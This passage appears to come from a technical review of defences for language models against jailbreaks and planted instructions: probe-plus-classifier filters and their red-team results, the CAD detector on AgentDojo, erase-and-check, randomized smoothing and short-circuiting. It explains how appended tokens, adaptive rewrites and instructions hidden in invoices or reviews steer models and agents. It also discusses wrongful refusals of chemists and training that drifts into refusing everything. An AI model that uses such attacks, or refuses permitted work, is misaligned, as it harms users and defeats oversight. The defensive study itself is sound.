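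2. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and refuses if the total is too high.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

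Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The loss therefore weights each position by the exponential of its averaged score. If three positions score −2, −1 and 4, the last gets 99% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

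| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Queries refused in production | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| one classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last column compares the classifiers with each other, not with the model they protect. If the oldest version adds 23.7% to the model's compute, as the 2025 system did, the newest adds about 0.8%. The 0.05% refusal rate includes refusals of any real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals is no higher. Cunningham's group compares the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but its rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

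The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if attempts were independent. The target questions and rewards also changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

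A jailbreak can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. Attackers on text classifiers don't have a comparable problem, because they only need a wrong label.

These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most conversations don't involve those subjects, which helps keep false alarms rare. The false alarms may still be concentrated among a few users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, so a chemist might get far more wrongful refusals than the average user.

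### Instructions planted in documents

A chatbot that acts as an agent, for example by paying bills, also reads emails and web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. A detector of planted instructions has to consider the context. "Transfer the money to this account" is normal in an invoice the user has asked the agent to pay, but suspicious in a restaurant review.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, published in August, describe a detector called CAD that judges each sentence and deletes the suspicious ones. If φ turns text into an embedding, q is the user's request, s the document and sⱼ one of its sentences, CAD computes

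φ(sⱼ) and φ(q + s) − φ(q + s without sⱼ).

The second quantity measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole text, similar to how GPS measures the effect of masking a word. A small network then classifies the two lists of numbers together.

Liu's group also trained this network adversarially in embedding space. For each malicious sentence, they shifted the embedding by one gradient step that made detection harder, changing each number in it by at most ε, and trained the network to flag the result. As an alternative, they trained on a language model's paraphrases, which are always real text, unlike shifted embeddings.

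The table gives results before adversarial training, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. PIGuard is another detector, DataFilter is a language model that removes instructions from documents, and DRIFT restricts what the agent may do. In the adaptive attack, the attacker rewrites its instructions after observing the defended agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
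|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

CAD stops the agent from completing about one in eight of the tasks it would otherwise complete. Adversarial training could lower the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, with a modest further loss of completed tasks. Training on shifted embeddings worked nearly as well as training on paraphrases, which is good evidence that this low-compute method can help against real text. The benefit varied by task. On banking tasks, successful attacks became much rarer with almost no loss of completed tasks, while on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, the agent completed far fewer tasks for a small gain in security.

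The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one against the undefended agent, so it isn't a worst case, and a better attack might do more damage to CAD.

### Proofs about a safety filter

Kumar and colleagues use the fact that many jailbreaks add text to a harmful request. If a defender deleted exactly the added tokens, the original request would remain. Their method, erase-and-check, tries the possible deletions:

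1. Run a safety filter on the prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter flags a request P and an attacker appends up to d tokens. One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is P itself, so it has to flag the prompt. The proof depends only on the filter's verdict on P and needs no random sampling or bounds on the network. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, which was 92% for the language model Llama 2 with instructions to act as a filter, and 100% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. With d = 20, erase-and-check correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

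The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the filter has to run this many times:

| Where the added tokens may be | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| at the end | 4 | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| scattered anywhere | 166,751 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

A faster variant checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, but gives no certificate. With DistilBERT it caught over 90% of attacks and took 0.03 seconds per prompt, which suggests that the full check at the end of a prompt would take about 0.1 seconds.

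Erase-and-check's certificate covers the filter, not the generated answer. If the filter misses the original request, the defence does not stop the model from answering it. The guarantee also excludes attackers who reword the request. It can even force erase-and-check to flag a harmless request. Suppose the filter flags "How do I get into my neighbour's house". Adding "with the key she left me" makes the question harmless, but erase-and-check still has to flag it.

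### A million noisy copies of each prompt

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector against replaced tokens. They use randomized smoothing, but average the detector's score over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. One version masks each token with probability β. As with random deletion, an attacker who replaces d tokens can lower the average score p only to

p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1, one replacement can lower the score by 0.9 and two can lower it by 0.99, so no certificate would be possible at the usual threshold of 0.5. Chen's detector therefore flags a prompt if the average score exceeds 0.000046, or roughly one copy in 22,000. Certification then requires an average above 0.99005 for two replacements and above 0.99905 for three, and it is impossible for five.

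With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens when the noise swapped tokens at random, and 2.00 when it masked them. This is close to the useful maximum for such short prompts, since the researchers estimate that the requests can remain harmful after an average of at most 2.12 replacements. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in a smaller test on six configurations, the average number of replacements covered fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but this doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag ordinary traffic.

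In another test, they added padding to each prompt and left its first ten tokens free of noise. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the certificates covered an average of 6.41 replacements in the rest of the prompt. The certificates don't cover insertions or deletions, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who appends a sentence.

Each certificate took a million noisy copies, or 17 minutes per prompt at a thousand copies a second. Using 10,000 copies would have lowered the average in the smaller test only from 1.63 to 1.37, so a version needing much less compute would lose fairly little.

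Chen's strongest attack failed on about 80% of prompts when the defence added random noise to Llama-3-8B's input. This figure is an upper bound on robustness, and the researchers consider it far too optimistic. The attack could append 20 tokens, enough to make a harmful request look harmless, and the noise probably just made effective tokens harder to find.

### Votes on generated answers

Smoothing can also apply to the answers themselves if they are sorted into classes. CluCERT did this for mathematics problems by treating each number as a class. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theory for models that take an image and a text and write an answer. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, generates an answer for each noisy copy, and uses a second language model, the oracle, to group the answers. The groups can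 be harmful and harmless answers, a robot's possible actions, or answers with the same meaning.

The oracle makes mistakes. If it errs at rate ε and puts a share q of the answers in the winning group, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. Whenever q is above one half, p is at least as large, so a defender who doesn't know ε can safely use q. This holds only if the oracle errs equally often in both directions. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless and the oracle passes 20% of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one. It then counts 56% of all answers as harmless, so the system could certify a model whose answers are mostly harmful.

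The certified distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), as in CISS. Seferis and colleagues used σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. At those settings, 100 unanimous answers certify a distance of 0.75, and 1,000 certify 1.23. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1.23 would change each colour value by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate covers only changes to the image within the certified distance, not changes to the text.

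On four graphics cards, generating up to about 50 answers took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer, because the cards can generate them in parallel. Generating 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38. A busy service would gain less from parallel generation, since it already fills its cards with other users' requests.

### Retraining the generator

Embedding-space adversarial training avoids the hours of searching for each attack string, which defeated Jain's group. As in FreeLB, a few gradient steps shift the embeddings of a harmful request. The min-max objective is unchanged, but the loss is now −ln p(refusal), where p(refusal) is the probability the model assigns to a suitable refusal. If the worst shift lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.20, the loss rises from 0.05 to 1.61. Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2024, shifts the activations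 in a later layer instead of the embeddings.

Both need a second term that preserves good answers to ordinary requests. Without it, the easiest solution is to refuse everything, as Jain's group found when it trained only on harmful prompts.

Representation rerouting, also known as short-circuiting, needs no search for harmful shifts. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Let a be the original model's activations on a text and a′ those of the model in training. On harmful texts, the method minimises

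max(0, cos(a, a′)),

and on ordinary texts it minimises the distance between a and a′. If a is (3, 4) and a′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96. Training might move a′ to (4, −3), where the cosine is 0. The model then no longer has the internal state from which it used to write the harmful answer, whatever prompt would have led there.

Neither latent adversarial training nor short-circuiting provides a certificate, and the direct evidence on their benefits and drawbacks is harder to use than the evidence for classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues cite both as related work, but their paid attackers tested only classifier systems. The CAD results show that a model trained on shifted embeddings can withstand real attacks, but only for a small detector with two classes. A generator has to keep all its other abilities, and the small changes in Jain's results came from a method that didn't stop the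 attack.

### Costs that carry over from BERT

Detection adds proportionally less computation to a large generative model than it did to BERT. RTD-Guard quadrupled the computation needed for classification with BERT, because the detector was about as large as the model it protected. A generative model is much larger than its detector and runs once for every token it writes, so a probe or a small classifier adds little. CAD changed the agent's average running time by less than 10% on both of its benchmarks. But services that rent a model can't use a probe, because a probe needs access to the model's activations.

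False alarms still matter most when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a detector catches 98 of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs. If it flagged 0.05% of harmless prompts, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and two alarms in three would be real. If it flagged 8.9%, the average for Jain's windowed perplexity filter across five models, it would raise about 8,900 false alarms, and only one alarm in 92 would be real. Jain and colleagues called such a false-alarm rate untenable, but that objection no longer applies to trained classifiers, at least for narrow subjects.

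Verification is practical only when the component being verified is small. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes a 300-token answer to a 40-token prompt. Running DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, 21 times for erase-and-check takes about 2% as much arithmetic as producing the answer. Running an 8-billion-parameter detector on a million noisy copies of the prompt takes over 100,000 times as much arithmetic as producing the answer. Bounds on every layer are even less practical, since they are already too loose for full-size BERT.

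Functional updates still add no computation to each prompt, but repeating the training for every new release requires more compute as models grow. The loss of clean accuracy also looks different in a generator, which can refuse a harmless question or answer it less well. A test on labelled texts would measure neither problem.
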